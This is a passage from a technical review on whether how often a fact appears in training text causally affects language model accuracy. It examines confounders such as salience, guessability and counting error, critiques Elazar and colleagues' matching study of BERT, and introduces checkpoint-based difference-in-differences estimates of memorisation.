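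Razeghi and colleagues compared multiplying by 24 with multiplying by 23. If frequency followed only the $1/n^2$ rule, 23 would be about 9% more frequent than 24. In the Pile it is less frequent, which fits with 24 being divisible by 2 and 3 while 23 is prime. If that divisibility also makes products of 24 easier to compute, a model would do better with 24 even if both numbers were equally common.

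In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) give evidence that a sum can be hard regardless of how often its numbers occur. They asked leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer. There are 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> twenty-digit numbers, far more than the tokens in any training corpus, so a random one has almost certainly never appeared in training. The same is true of a random sixty-digit number, so differences in how often the numbers themselves occur can't explain why the longer sums are harder.

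Most of the errors were of two kinds. The models either shifted one number sideways relative to the other or made a mistake in carrying where a column added up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked largely like independent accidents. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability $p$, its chance of getting a sum with $n$ of them right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Longer additions have more steps at which a model can fail. If the chance of error is $p$ = 1% per column, and errors are independent, the model gets all the columns right 95% of the time with five columns and about 60% of the time with fifty. Small numbers are both common in text and need few steps to add, so this effect makes accuracy rise more steeply with frequency. Long additions are also rarer in text than short ones, so exposure to the task may still play a part.

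Testing whether frequency stands in for simplicity requires separating the number of steps in a problem from the rarity of its numbers, but the usual measures combine them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) sums the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a mathematics question, which is meant to capture both the extra digits in larger numbers and their expected rarity in training data. Adjusting for this sum would remove some of any frequency effect along with the effect of arithmetic difficulty. A cleaner comparison would use numbers that are common for cultural reasons. For example, 1984 is presumably much more common than 1784, but adding 12 to either takes the same steps.

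### Facts that a model can guess

A fact is simple in a different sense if its wording reveals the answer. *E-BERT* (2019) pointed out that a model can answer "Apple" to a question about who makes the Apple Watch by copying part of the name, and can guess that someone with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian, which is often correct. Neither answer requires the model to have learned anything about that product or person.

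The first case inflates the correlation. Every sentence that contains "Apple Watch" also contains "Apple", so a string search returns the highest co-occurrence count possible for that subject, and the model gets the answer right. The second case can weaken the correlation. A model may correctly guess the language of a person whom the corpus hardly mentions, which raises accuracy for rare subjects and flattens the curve. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) studied facts that were absent from the training text but that the model could still predict. It sorted them into facts whose subject and answer share words, facts with cues in a name, and the rest.

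The remedy is to remove guessable questions. *E-BERT* deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name and questions where BERT associated the person's name with the right answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) kept only 4 of the 24 relations in a standard question set: a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. These relations have many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Removing questions this way leaves a much narrower set of facts to test.

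Filtering examples by popularity can also produce a correlation with frequency. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) collected examples of guessing by looking for answers that a model ranked in its top three under only one wording of a question. It first discarded subjects above a popularity threshold, because the model had probably memorised facts about them. This is a reasonable way to find clear examples of guesses, but in a comparison with recalled facts, the guesses would concern less popular subjects partly because the filter had removed the popular ones.

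### Prominence in the world

Salience is the hardest of the four to deal with because it influences nearly everything else. People write more about a prominent thing, describe it from more angles and set more quiz questions about it. Those extra quiz questions may let a model train on the test question itself. *What Improves During Pretraining?* searched 55 billion tokens of web text for long word sequences from its six benchmarks and found matches for only 2% to 3% of the items in its low- and high-variability groups. Most matches came from source pages such as WikiHow, not answer keys. The search covered a sample of the web, so it can't rule out copying, but it gives no sign that copying is common.

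Researchers usually measure salience by Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* compared page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024 with entity counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. It also asked the models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products), the study drew 5,000 entities at random and kept the 200 with the lowest corpus counts and the 200 with the highest. The table gives rank correlations with the corpus count, averaged over the five types.

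| Measure | All entities | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Judgments of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The figures in the first column are high largely because of the sampling. A ranking that put every common entity above every rare one, but was random within each group, would have a correlation of 0.75. The other two columns are more informative. In both, the models' judgments match the counts better than page views do, and the gap is widest among rare entities.

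This is some evidence that exposure shapes a model's judgments of popularity. However, every correlation in the table is with the corpus count. Showing that the judgments depend on exposure rather than salience would require comparing entities with equal page views but different counts, which the study doesn't report. Page views are also an imperfect control, since an old village or a minor battle can appear in many books without attracting many readers online.

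For factual questions, Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of their largest model's accuracy. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor, ahead of the page views of either. This is evidence against the idea that frequency merely stands in for page views. It is weaker evidence against salience in general, because the number of shared passages also reflects how closely the subject and answer are connected, which page views of a single entity can't measure.

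Salience can also lead a model to the right answer when it doesn't know the fact. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models lean towards the better-known option in multiple-choice questions. If a model always chose the most famous option, its accuracy would rise steeply with the popularity of the right answer, even if it had learned nothing about the subject. In the question sets studied, the right answer is often less popular than the wrong ones, so this tendency makes models lose many points on rare answers. A test could remove the advantage of popular answers by giving each right answer wrong alternatives of similar popularity.

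### Many mentions or many kinds of mention

Prominent facts appear in more text and in more kinds of text. In a natural corpus the two nearly always rise together, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated them by training very small models on artificial sequences. Each fact was a pair of arbitrary tokens, such as a subject and its answer. The researchers inserted each pair into a *template*, which set the pair's two positions and the statistical pattern of the surrounding tokens.

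Behnia and colleagues used 100 facts and ten templates. They varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared, from one to nine, while keeping the total number of appearances roughly equal. They then gave the trained model the first half of a sequence, which included the subject, and checked whether it produced the right answer in the second half. Some tests used combinations of fact and template from training, and others used new ones.

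Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. When the position of the pair differed between templates, models that had trained on each fact in only one or two templates failed badly in new ones, and further training did not help. When the position was always the same, training on few templates per fact caused only a slight delay. So two models can train on a fact equally often, yet one can be unable to use it in a new context.

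More variety slowed learning, and after 3,000 training steps the models with intermediate variety did best. With longer training, the high-variety models overtook the low-variety ones. In a real corpus, variety might therefore hurt a model's performance on facts it has only begun to learn and improve its performance on facts it has had longer to learn. The models were tiny and their "facts" had no meaning, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown. The experiment does show that the number of mentions and the variety of contexts can have separate effects.

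If natural text works the same way, a study that counts only mentions will attribute some of the effect of variety to repetition. This bias matters most to a developer who plans to repeat existing documents, because doing so raises the count without adding variety. Comparing the two sets of Pythia models offers a rough check, because one set was trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, which lowers a fact's count without much reducing the variety of its contexts.

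### Topics that teach related facts

A model can learn about a fact from text that never states it. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about French football may correctly answer that an obscure midfielder from Lyon is a French citizen, because almost everyone in similar pages is. Facts in well-covered topics tend to have high counts and also benefit from this surrounding text, which steepens the curve of accuracy against frequency. But the surrounding text also helps with the rarest facts in the topic, which flattens the curve.

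In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a result about OLMo 2 that fits this account. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities whose names appear exactly once in the training text. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations scored 84% on rare facts, while the model's own answers scored 54%. One mention is very little repetition, so other text may well have helped, but the entity may also appear under a different name, or the question may contain clues. The gap between the two scores suggests that rarity makes a fact harder to express as well as to store.

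The natural test is to compare common and rare facts within one topic or one type of relation. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned the largest share of facts about countries late in the run, between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the largest share of facts about religion between 60,000 and 80,000. A curve that pools relations mixes such differences with those due to frequency. Comparing within a topic removes them, but it also discards any benefit the whole topic gets from more text. A developer considering adding a large collection of medical articles would want to include that benefit.

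### When the count is wrong

All of this assumes the count measures exposure correctly. A search for "Buffalo" returns passages about the city, the animal and the Buffalo Bills football team, and misses passages that call the city "his hometown". To address both problems, Gottesman and colleagues annotated Wikipedia using hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and phrases such as "the team" refer to. They then had another language model judge samples of the retrieved passages.

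At least 97% of the passages found through the annotations were about the right entity, regardless of how many were retrieved. For an exact search on the main name, the figure fell to 84% as the search retrieved more passages. For a search that ignored capitalization and included other names for the entity, it fell to 27%. Adding alternative names made the results worse overall here, although it is the obvious way to catch missed mentions.

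Even a correct match may teach the model little. About 40% of Kandpal's relevant documents contained nothing useful. Gottesman and colleagues looked at pairs of entities that occurred together in more than a thousand passages, and found that a larger share of the passages named both entities explicitly when their model got the fact right. The mentions that a string search misses may therefore be mostly those that teach the model least.

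Random errors in the count flatten the curve, and adjusting for other variables makes this worse. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in the measured log count is random error. Even without confounding, the estimated slope will be 80% of the true one. Now adjust for page views, and suppose that they account for half of the variation in the measured count. The adjustment removes genuine variation and leaves all the error, so genuine variation now makes up 0.3 of the remaining 0.5:

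$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

The slope falls to 60% of its true value, though page views have no effect of their own in this example. A researcher might take the drop as evidence of confounding.

### The reply: adjustment can remove a real effect

Defenders of the frequency explanation can answer that several of these variables are partly mediators. Higher frequency leads to names being split into fewer tokens, makes answers familiar and usually brings more varied contexts, so a comparison that holds all of these fixed removes part of frequency's effect.

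The problem is most serious when researchers use a language model to measure how difficult an item is. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) show how closely a model's probabilities can follow word counts. They studied *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. People tend to rate words with higher surprisal as more novel metaphors, and some researchers take this as evidence that a metaphor feels new because it is unpredictable in context.

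Momen and Zarrieß compared how well surprisal and word frequency predict novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words, using the Pythia models. Frequency predicted the ratings better than surprisal did in every model. In the smallest model, surprisal came closest after 128 training steps, when its correlation with the ratings reached 0.62. Its correlation with word rarity in the training text was then 0.95, so the model's probabilities reflected little more than word counts. After further training, the correlation with the ratings fell to 0.45 and the correlation with rarity fell to about 0.60. Frequency is the confounder in this study, but the result also matters when frequency is the supposed cause, because adjusting for a model's probabilities means adjusting partly for frequency.

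*What Improves During Pretraining?* shows why such an adjustment is hard to interpret. By the end of training, accuracy was 7.3 points higher on its high-variability items than on its low-variability items, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Adjusting for the average log-probability that the eight yearly models gave each item reduced the gap to 3.7 points. Adjusting also for how well those models distinguished right answers from wrong ones reduced it to 1.4. Difficulty may explain most of the gap, but the yearly models were trained on web text, so difficulty as measured by them depends partly on what is rare on the web.

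In the study's regression on OLMo-7B-0724, answer frequency explained about 2% of the leftover variation (a partial R² of 0.021), though it was still the strongest predictor and temporal variability added only about 0.1%. The regression predicted progress after 83 billion tokens, by which point the model may already have learned many of the common answers, and lower frequency went with larger gains. The small partial R² is therefore weak evidence of how much frequency contributes to accuracy at the end of training, and critics would have little basis for citing it to show that frequency hardly matters.

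The reply doesn't work for every variable. Repetition in a corpus doesn't shorten a name in characters, reduce the number of carries in a sum or make a town more important, so adjusting for these properties removes none of the effect of repetition. Adjusting for salience is still hard in practice because corpus counts vary much less among equally prominent things, and counting error makes up more of the variation that remains.

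## The view that matching on co-occurrence counts can isolate the effect

Matching is a way to control for a subject's salience without measuring it. The researcher compares two possible answers to the same question, one of which appears with the subject more often in the corpus than the other. The subject's fame, the length of its name and the topic of the question are the same for both answers, so none of them can explain a model's preference for the answer that appears with the subject more often. Elazar and colleagues' 2022 study of BERT used this idea and is still the main attempt to estimate the effect of co-occurrence counts without altering training text.

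### Three shortcuts and what to adjust for

Elazar and colleagues asked a narrower question than whether models know frequent facts better. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ...", it could ignore the word "born" and pick the place that most often appears near Obama's name. They looked for three shortcuts of this kind:

- *Exact match*: the model repeats the object from a sentence that occurs word for word in the corpus.
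- *Pattern–object*: the model gives the object that appears most often with the wording of the prompt, whatever the subject.
- *Subject–object*: the model gives the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the wording.

The outcome is therefore 1 if the model's answer is the object the shortcut would pick and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer is correct.

In the part of their causal graph that leads up to the corpus, the subject, relation and object determine whether a fact is true, and the true facts determine how often a subject and an object share a sentence. The relation determines the possible wordings, and wording, truth and co-occurrence together produce the sentences. A standard algorithm called *d-separation* then works out from the graph which variables to adjust for. It gave a version of the backdoor formula for each shortcut:

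$$P(Y \mid do(U)) = \sum_{p,t,c} P(Y \mid U, p, t, c)\,P(p, t, c)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(T_{\text{pattern}})) = \sum_{u} P(Y \mid T_{\text{pattern}}, u)\,P(u)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(T_{\text{subject}})) = \sum_{c} P(Y \mid T_{\text{subject}}, c)\,P(c)$$

$U$ is 1 if the corpus contains the complete sentence. $T_{\text{pattern}}$ is 1 if the object is the one that appears most often with the wording, and $T_{\text{subject}}$ is 1 if the object is the one that appears most often with the subject. The sums run over the wording $p$, the truth of the fact $t$, the subject–object count $c$ and the values $u$ of $U$.

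An algorithm can only find confounders that are included in the graph. The graph has no node for how common an object is on its own, so none of the formulas adjusts for it, and only the exact-match formula adjusts for whether the fact is true. Both omissions matter for the subject–object result, the one most relevant to the frequency debate.

### Choosing what to compare

Language models rarely get the type of an answer wrong, so comparing Chicago with "math" as Obama's birthplace would reveal nothing about co-occurrence. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared only objects that occur with the same relation in their knowledge base, and they made each model choose its answer from those objects. They call this *type preservation*.

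For the subject–object shortcut, they also wanted prompts to which the knowledge base's answer is wrong. A model that attends only to the subject should give the same object whatever the rest of the sentence means. Wordings from other relations were unsuitable because the original answer might still be correct, as many people work in the country where they were born, and a different relation often calls for a different type of answer. Instead, one team member wrote 194 *anti-patterns* for 35 relations, which keep the type of answer but change the meaning, and another checked them. For example, "X worked for Y" becomes "X acquired Y", and "X plays Y music" becomes "X never listens to Y music".

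*Matching* then pairs each treated case with the most similar untreated one. For the subject–object shortcut, the treated case is a subject's most frequent object, and its match is the next most frequent object for the same subject and wording. Pattern–object pairs likewise use the two objects that appear most often with a given wording. Exact-match pairs keep the same fact but change the wording. BERT's training text contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". The model in the published example answered "Alberta" to both prompts, so this pair is no evidence of the exact-match shortcut.

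Finally, they sorted the subject–object counts into five bins: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and over 1,000. They expected the order of magnitude of a count to matter more than its exact value.

### Safari and Paris

The table below illustrates the comparison with the published examples for the subject–object shortcut. The number after each object is the number of sentences that contain both it and the subject.

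| Prompt | Most frequent object | Next most frequent | Model's answer | Treated outcome | Control outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari is a product of ... | Apple (269) | Google (256) | Apple | 1 | 0 |
| Safari was sold to ... | Apple (269) | Google (256) | Boeing | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, the capital of ... | France (31,535) | Germany (3,042) | France | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of ... | France (31,535) | Germany (3,042) | France | 1 | 0 |

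The original table has "False" for the treated outcome in the first Paris row, even though the model's answer and the object are both France. That looks like a mistake, so the table here follows the written definition.

The model gives only one answer to each prompt. The treated outcome is 1 if that answer is the most frequent object, and the control outcome is 1 if it is the runner-up. Before any adjustment, the estimated effect is the share of prompts on which the model gives the most frequent object minus the share on which it gives the runner-up. For these four prompts, that is 75% minus 0%.

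The second and fourth prompts are anti-patterns. On Safari, the model changed its answer when the meaning changed, which is evidence against the shortcut. On Paris, it gave France even though the sentence contains "not". The model missed the negation, but not necessarily because of the count of 31,535. A model that had properly learned the capital of France but was bad at negation would make the same mistake.

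### The estimates

Elazar and colleagues tested 32 models: the two original BERT models, 25 MultiBERTs (retrainings of BERT-base with different random starting weights and data orders), four sizes of a more compact model called ALBERT, and the RoBERTa that they trained themselves. Of the 32, 26 are versions of BERT-base. All are gap-filling models from 2018 to 2022, so their scores are now of historical interest, and we can infer little about current models from the size of the effects. The table gives the average treatment effects in percentage points.

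| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (range over four sizes) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Two details of the paper need correcting. The text lists the MultiBERT averages as 9.12, 3.73 and 17.83, but the paper's table reverses the first two. The table is almost certainly right, since BERT-base has the same architecture and scored 2.95 and 12.42. The formula for the average treatment effect also subtracts the treated mean from the untreated mean, which would make all these effects negative. An artificial model that always follows the shortcut scores +100 in the paper, so the actual calculation must have used the opposite order.

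The 18.54 estimated for BERT-base is the gap between how often the model gives the most frequent object and how often it gives the runner-up. Elazar and colleagues interpret it as the percentage of predictions that are based on the most frequent object, but the estimate doesn't support that reading. The model can give only one answer at a time, so each answer that switches from the runner-up to the most frequent object widens the gap by two. Suppose a model would give Apple and Google 15% of the time each if their counts were equal, and a higher count for Apple moves five percentage points from Google to Apple. The model then gives Apple 20% of the time and Google 10%, so the estimated effect is ten points even though Apple gained only five.

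The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the MultiBERTs, the subject–object effect was 0.01 for a person's occupation, 1.93 for place of birth and 1.96 for field of work, but 50.78 for a place's continent, 57.64 for capitals and 57.73 for a product's manufacturer. The paper's motivating example, Obama's birthplace, therefore belongs to a relation where this shortcut has little effect. The effects of the other two shortcuts also varied widely, from about zero to 42 points (for religion) for exact match and from zero to 50.34 (for group membership) for pattern–object.

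RoBERTa was trained on the same text as BERT, so its corpus counts, matched pairs and corpus-level confounders are the same. Yet its subject–object effect is less than a third of BERT-base's, while its pattern–object effect is larger. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation, because the subject–object effects of the 25 MultiBERTs had a standard deviation of only 0.58. BERT and ALBERT had a second training task, judging how two passages relate, that RoBERTa lacked. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may be the cause, but they didn't test it. Whatever the cause, the effect of these corpus statistics differs between models trained on the same corpus.

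### What a fixed subject and prompt leave open

The design removes much of the confounding. In the raw matched pairs, the subject's name, salience and topic and the difficulty of the prompt are exactly equal, without relying on page views or other rough measures. Each gap also takes a single token, which largely removes the advantage that short answers have under some scoring rules. The remaining differences are between the two objects, which may differ in the length of their names in letters, which probably matters little, and in how common each is overall, which probably matters more.

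An object that shares many sentences with one subject tends to share many sentences with other subjects too. A model that favours common place names will therefore often give the object that co-occurs most with a subject, even if it has learned nothing about that subject. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, give an example in which GPT-J gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London instead of Detroit. London appears with Mitchell in 246 documents of the Pile and Detroit in 19. But London is presumably also much more common overall, so the example cannot show whether the error came from London's co-occurrence with Mitchell or from its overall frequency.

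Models' preference for popular answers seems to vary in strength by relation. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured an entity's popularity by its number of linked Wikipedia pages in different languages. When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, its answer had a median of 186 such pages, compared with 75 for the right answer. When it gave the wrong director for a film, its answer had a median of 5, compared with 21 for the right one. Many of Elazar's relations have places as answers, so the basketball result is more worrying for the design.

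A partial remedy is to replace the raw count with *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(s,o) = \log \frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

For a fixed subject, one object has a higher PMI than another only if its percentage lead in sentences shared with the subject is larger than its percentage lead in overall frequency. "Apple" appears in 5% more sentences about Safari than "Google" does. If "Apple" were 10% more frequent than "Google" in the whole corpus, "Google" would have the higher PMI, and the treated and control cases would swap.

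Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used PMI in this way for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They generated 200,000 images that each combine an object to recognise with an accessory. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. When they pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs, the gap was 10 points. Single-word counts can't easily explain these gaps, so the pair count seems to have a separate effect, at least for images. The pairs may still differ in other ways, such as how confusable the two objects look.

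### The most frequent object is often the right answer

When the most frequent object is also the true one, as with Apple for the maker of Safari or Paris for the capital of France, a model that has learned the fact and a model that follows the shortcut give the same answer. Suppose a model knows the answer to a quarter of the prompts and spreads its other answers evenly. If the true answer is the top object in 60% of the known cases and the runner-up in 20%, the estimated effect is 0.25 × (60 − 20) = 10 points, even though the model never uses the shortcut.

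The third formula adjusts for the count but does not remove this problem, because among pairs with similar counts, the true object is still more likely to be the top one. The differences between relations may reflect the same problem. A capital probably appears most often with its own country, and a product with its maker, while a person often appears more with the city where they worked than with their birthplace. The effect is large in the relations where the top object is likely to be true and close to zero for birthplaces. Either a real shortcut or ordinary knowledge could produce this pattern.

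Elazar and colleagues give two answers. One is a control they call the perfect model, which always gives the knowledge base's answer. It scored 1.62 for exact match, 0 for pattern–object and 0.23 for subject–object. If factual knowledge alone produces a subject–object effect of 0.23, it cannot account for BERT's 18.54.

That 0.23 is hard to reconcile with Kang and Choi's results. They ranked the possible answers to each question only by how many documents in the Pile mention them together with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers that occur with the relation, the top one was right for about 60% of facts, which is as accurate as GPT-J. If the true answer ranks first in 60% of cases, it ranks second in at most 40%, so a perfect model should score at least 20 points on the factual prompts before any adjustment. Anti-patterns would dilute this score, but they would have to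 make up about 99% of all prompts to bring it down to 0.23. Kang and Choi's counts could differ because they used documents in the Pile rather than sentences in Wikipedia and books, and the adjustment for count bins could also lower the score. But the gap is large, and Elazar and colleagues say only that the low scores follow from their experimental design. Until someone explains the figure, it is a weak defence against the objection.

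Their other answer is to use anti-patterns, which are prompts that give a well-informed model no reason to prefer the knowledge base's object. This is a good idea, but the published effects pool the factual prompts with the anti-patterns, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes. Some anti-patterns also leave the original answer plausible. In "Writers from Y wrote the series X", the network that first aired the series is a sensible guess for Y. In "X invented Y music", the musician's own genre is the best answer available.

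A cleaner test would keep only the facts for which neither of the two objects is true. Kang and Choi come close to this by examining GPT-J's mistakes. In 38% of them, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The share rose from 0% when the right answer had the highest count of all candidates to 95% when it never appeared with the subject. Most of that rise is automatic, because the lower the right answer ranks, the more wrong answers there are above it. The mistakes are more informative when the right answer ranks about second, because only one or two words then have higher counts. GPT-J chose one of those words in 15% of these mistakes, far more often than random guessing among many candidates would predict. This is better evidence that models lean towards words that often appear with the subject, although it doesn't control for how common those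 words are overall.

### The treatment is rank, not count

In the subject–object analysis, the treatment is being the most frequent object, whether the lead is small or large. Deleting 14 of the 269 sentences that mention Safari with Apple would put Google on top, as would adding 14 sentences about Safari and Google. Putting Germany above France for Paris would require deleting 28,494 sentences about Paris and France. The analysis codes all of these as the same change from 1 to 0. In a corpus of Wikipedia and thousands of books, 14 sentences are unlikely to have much effect on what a model says about Safari, so Apple's win in that pair probably comes from something else, such as the fact that Apple makes the product.

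The adjustment for count bins makes the estimate still harder to interpret, because it partly undoes the matching. The formula compares treated and control cases within a bin, but the two members of a pair often fall into different bins. Consider some invented figures:

| | Count of top object | Model gives it | Count of runner-up | Model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous subjects | 5,000 | 60% | 500 | 10% |
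| Obscure subjects | 500 | 20% | 50 | 10% |

The matched pairs give a gap of 50 points for the famous subjects and 10 points for the obscure ones. But in the bin for counts of 101 to 1,000, the treated cases are the top objects of the obscure subjects and the control cases are the runners-up of the famous ones. The 10-point gap in that bin therefore compares different subjects, which reintroduces the confounding by fame that the matching had removed. In a real corpus, this will tend to happen in every bin, because a runner-up usually belongs to a more prominent subject than a top object with the same count.

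The formula also holds the count roughly fixed, so it estimates the effect of ranking first at a given order of magnitude, not the effect of raising the count.

A better analysis of the same pairs would drop the bins and plot the model's preference for the top object against the ratio of the two counts. If co-occurrence drives the answer, the preference should be near zero for pairs like Apple and Google and grow steadily towards pairs like France and Germany. A large preference at a ratio of 1.05 would suggest confounding, and its size would roughly indicate how much.

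Elazar and colleagues saved the retrained RoBERTa after each of 83 passes through the corpus. The subject–object effect levelled off after about 20 passes. Each extra pass raises all the exposure counts in proportion and leaves ranks and ratios unchanged, so the plateau fits the idea that relative frequency matters more than the absolute number of exposures. However, the effect may also have reached a ceiling. The exact-match effect stayed around zero for the first 30 passes and then climbed slowly to 5.39, as one would expect if a model memorises sentences word for word only after many repetitions.

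### How Elazar and colleagues defend the causal reading

Their main argument is a comparison with untrained models. When Elazar and colleagues ran the whole analysis on models with random weights, the subject–object effects were between −0.12 and 0.48, so the way they built the pairs does not create an effect by itself. The check is less reassuring for the pattern–object shortcut, where untrained models scored from −3.52 to 3.58, a range that includes ALBERT-base's effect of 3.10.

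The random-weights control shows that the effects arise in training, but not what causes them. In training, a model also learns which words are common overall and which facts are true, and either could make it prefer the top object. A model with random weights has learned none of this, so the control can't distinguish these explanations from the one under test.

They also consider whether relying on co-occurrence is a fault at all. If a model's training data didn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace, Rome would be a sensible guess from his Italian name. They reply that their facts come from a knowledge base based on Wikipedia, which the models trained on, so the models shouldn't need to guess. But they concede elsewhere that a model may not have retained every fact it trained on. For a forgotten fact, an informed guess is still the best a model can do, and the term that appears most often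 with the subject is a reasonable guess.

They call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies, including their own, and say that others may want to revise their causal graph. They leave to future work a sensitivity analysis, which would estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the result. Even so, they conclude that the shortcuts causally affect the models' predictions. Other researchers have been more cautious. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) mentions the causal graph but describes the finding as a correlation. In *Rewriting History* (2025), which retrains models on altered text, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues class the 2022 study as observational. They also call co-occurrence a heuristic, because only a fraction of the documents that contain both names could be used to answer the question.

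The most defensible reading lies between the two. BERT and ALBERT prefer the object that co-occurs most often with a subject to the next most frequent one, and the subject's own name or fame cannot easily explain most of that preference. The design cannot show how much of it comes from the co-occurrence count and how much from whether the object is correct or popular in general.

### Few later studies match on corpus counts

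Hardly anyone has repeated the exercise with newer models. Merullo and colleagues said they made no causal claim because of the cost of training a counterfactual model. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the proportions of different sources in a corpus as a treatment whose effect can be measured, but lists estimating that effect as a research opportunity. The closest recent work either adjusts for counts without matching or matches on frequency for another purpose.

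Ni and colleagues computed *partial correlations*, which measure the association between two variables after removing what each shares with the others. For questions about film directors, Llama-3-8B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.22 with the co-occurrence of film and director, 0.20 with the film's popularity and −0.02 with the director's popularity. The popularity of the right answer therefore added almost nothing once the other two were fixed, which mildly supports Elazar's design. The film's popularity correlated with accuracy about as strongly as co-occurrence did, but comparing two answers to one question removes that kind of confounder. However, the counts come from Wikipedia rather than from the models' training text, and Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

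White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, applied matching to grammar. Their test items are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "this taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "this taxonomy alters this dealerships". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase generated three sets of 67,000 pairs, one with common words, one with rare words and one with very rare words, and kept the grammatical contrasts the same across sets. The typical word in the common set is about 160 times as frequent as the typical word in the rarest set.

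In every model, the probability of the sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Both sentences in most pairs contain the same rare words, so most of the penalty for rarity cancels. Accuracy fell more where the correct choice depends on a property of the particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. The estimated effect of frequency can therefore be large or small for the same model and words, depending on whether the outcome is probability or a choice between matched alternatives. The word frequencies come from a general list rather than from any model's corpus, and rare words tend to split into more tokens, so these results do not cleanly isolate the effect of exposure.

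*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether Pythia-160M's output weights group words by meaning, and controls for frequency rather than studying its effect. It compares each real category with random sets of tokens matched on frequency, character length and broad type, such as digits or capitalised words. When no suitable token is left, the procedure relaxes the match. Matching on several variables at once usually requires this compromise, and a study of rare facts would soon need it. The study also takes its frequencies from a held-out sample rather than the training text.

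Matching remains useful even when researchers can control the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a copy of an OLMo 2 model on the same text in the same order as the original, plus some extra documents. They had paired each inserted document with a similar one that they left out, matching the 7,814 pairs on source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand. Among 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, a single exposure improved prediction of the inserted document by 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability) relative to its partner. But the copy also predicted scientific papers that were never inserted better than the original did, by 0.0421 nats per token, which is more than the 0.0232 that inserted papers gained over their partners. Training on some papers evidently helps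 a model predict others like them. Without the matched partners, the researchers would have attributed this general improvement to exposure to the individual documents.

Randomisation makes matching unnecessary. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) estimates how giving Wikipedia articles extra weight in training affects memorisation, using a random split of the articles into training and test sets. The two groups should then be about equal in fame, length, topic and any unmeasured traits. Corpus counts, such as 269 sentences about Safari for Apple and 256 for Google, offer no such split because they were not assigned at random.

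## The view that comparing training checkpoints can isolate the effect

Matching compares two answers in a finished model, where a correct or well-known answer may have an advantage that its co-occurrence count did not create. Checkpoints let a researcher compare how well a model predicts the same passage before and after training on it. The passage's wording, topic and difficulty stay the same, so they cannot explain why the model predicts it much better just after training on it. But the model is also getting better at predicting text in general, and the researcher has to subtract that improvement. Economists use *difference-in-differences* (DiD) to handle the same problem. To estimate whether a new law raised employment in one state, they take the change in employment there and subtract the change in a similar state without the law.

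*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. It is the most careful use of checkpoints to estimate causal effects, but it covers single passages rather than common facts.

### The effect of training on one passage

Lesci and colleagues define *memorisation* as the causal effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict that passage. They measure this ability by the passage's *log-likelihood*, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Log-likelihood is negative, and values closer to zero indicate better prediction.

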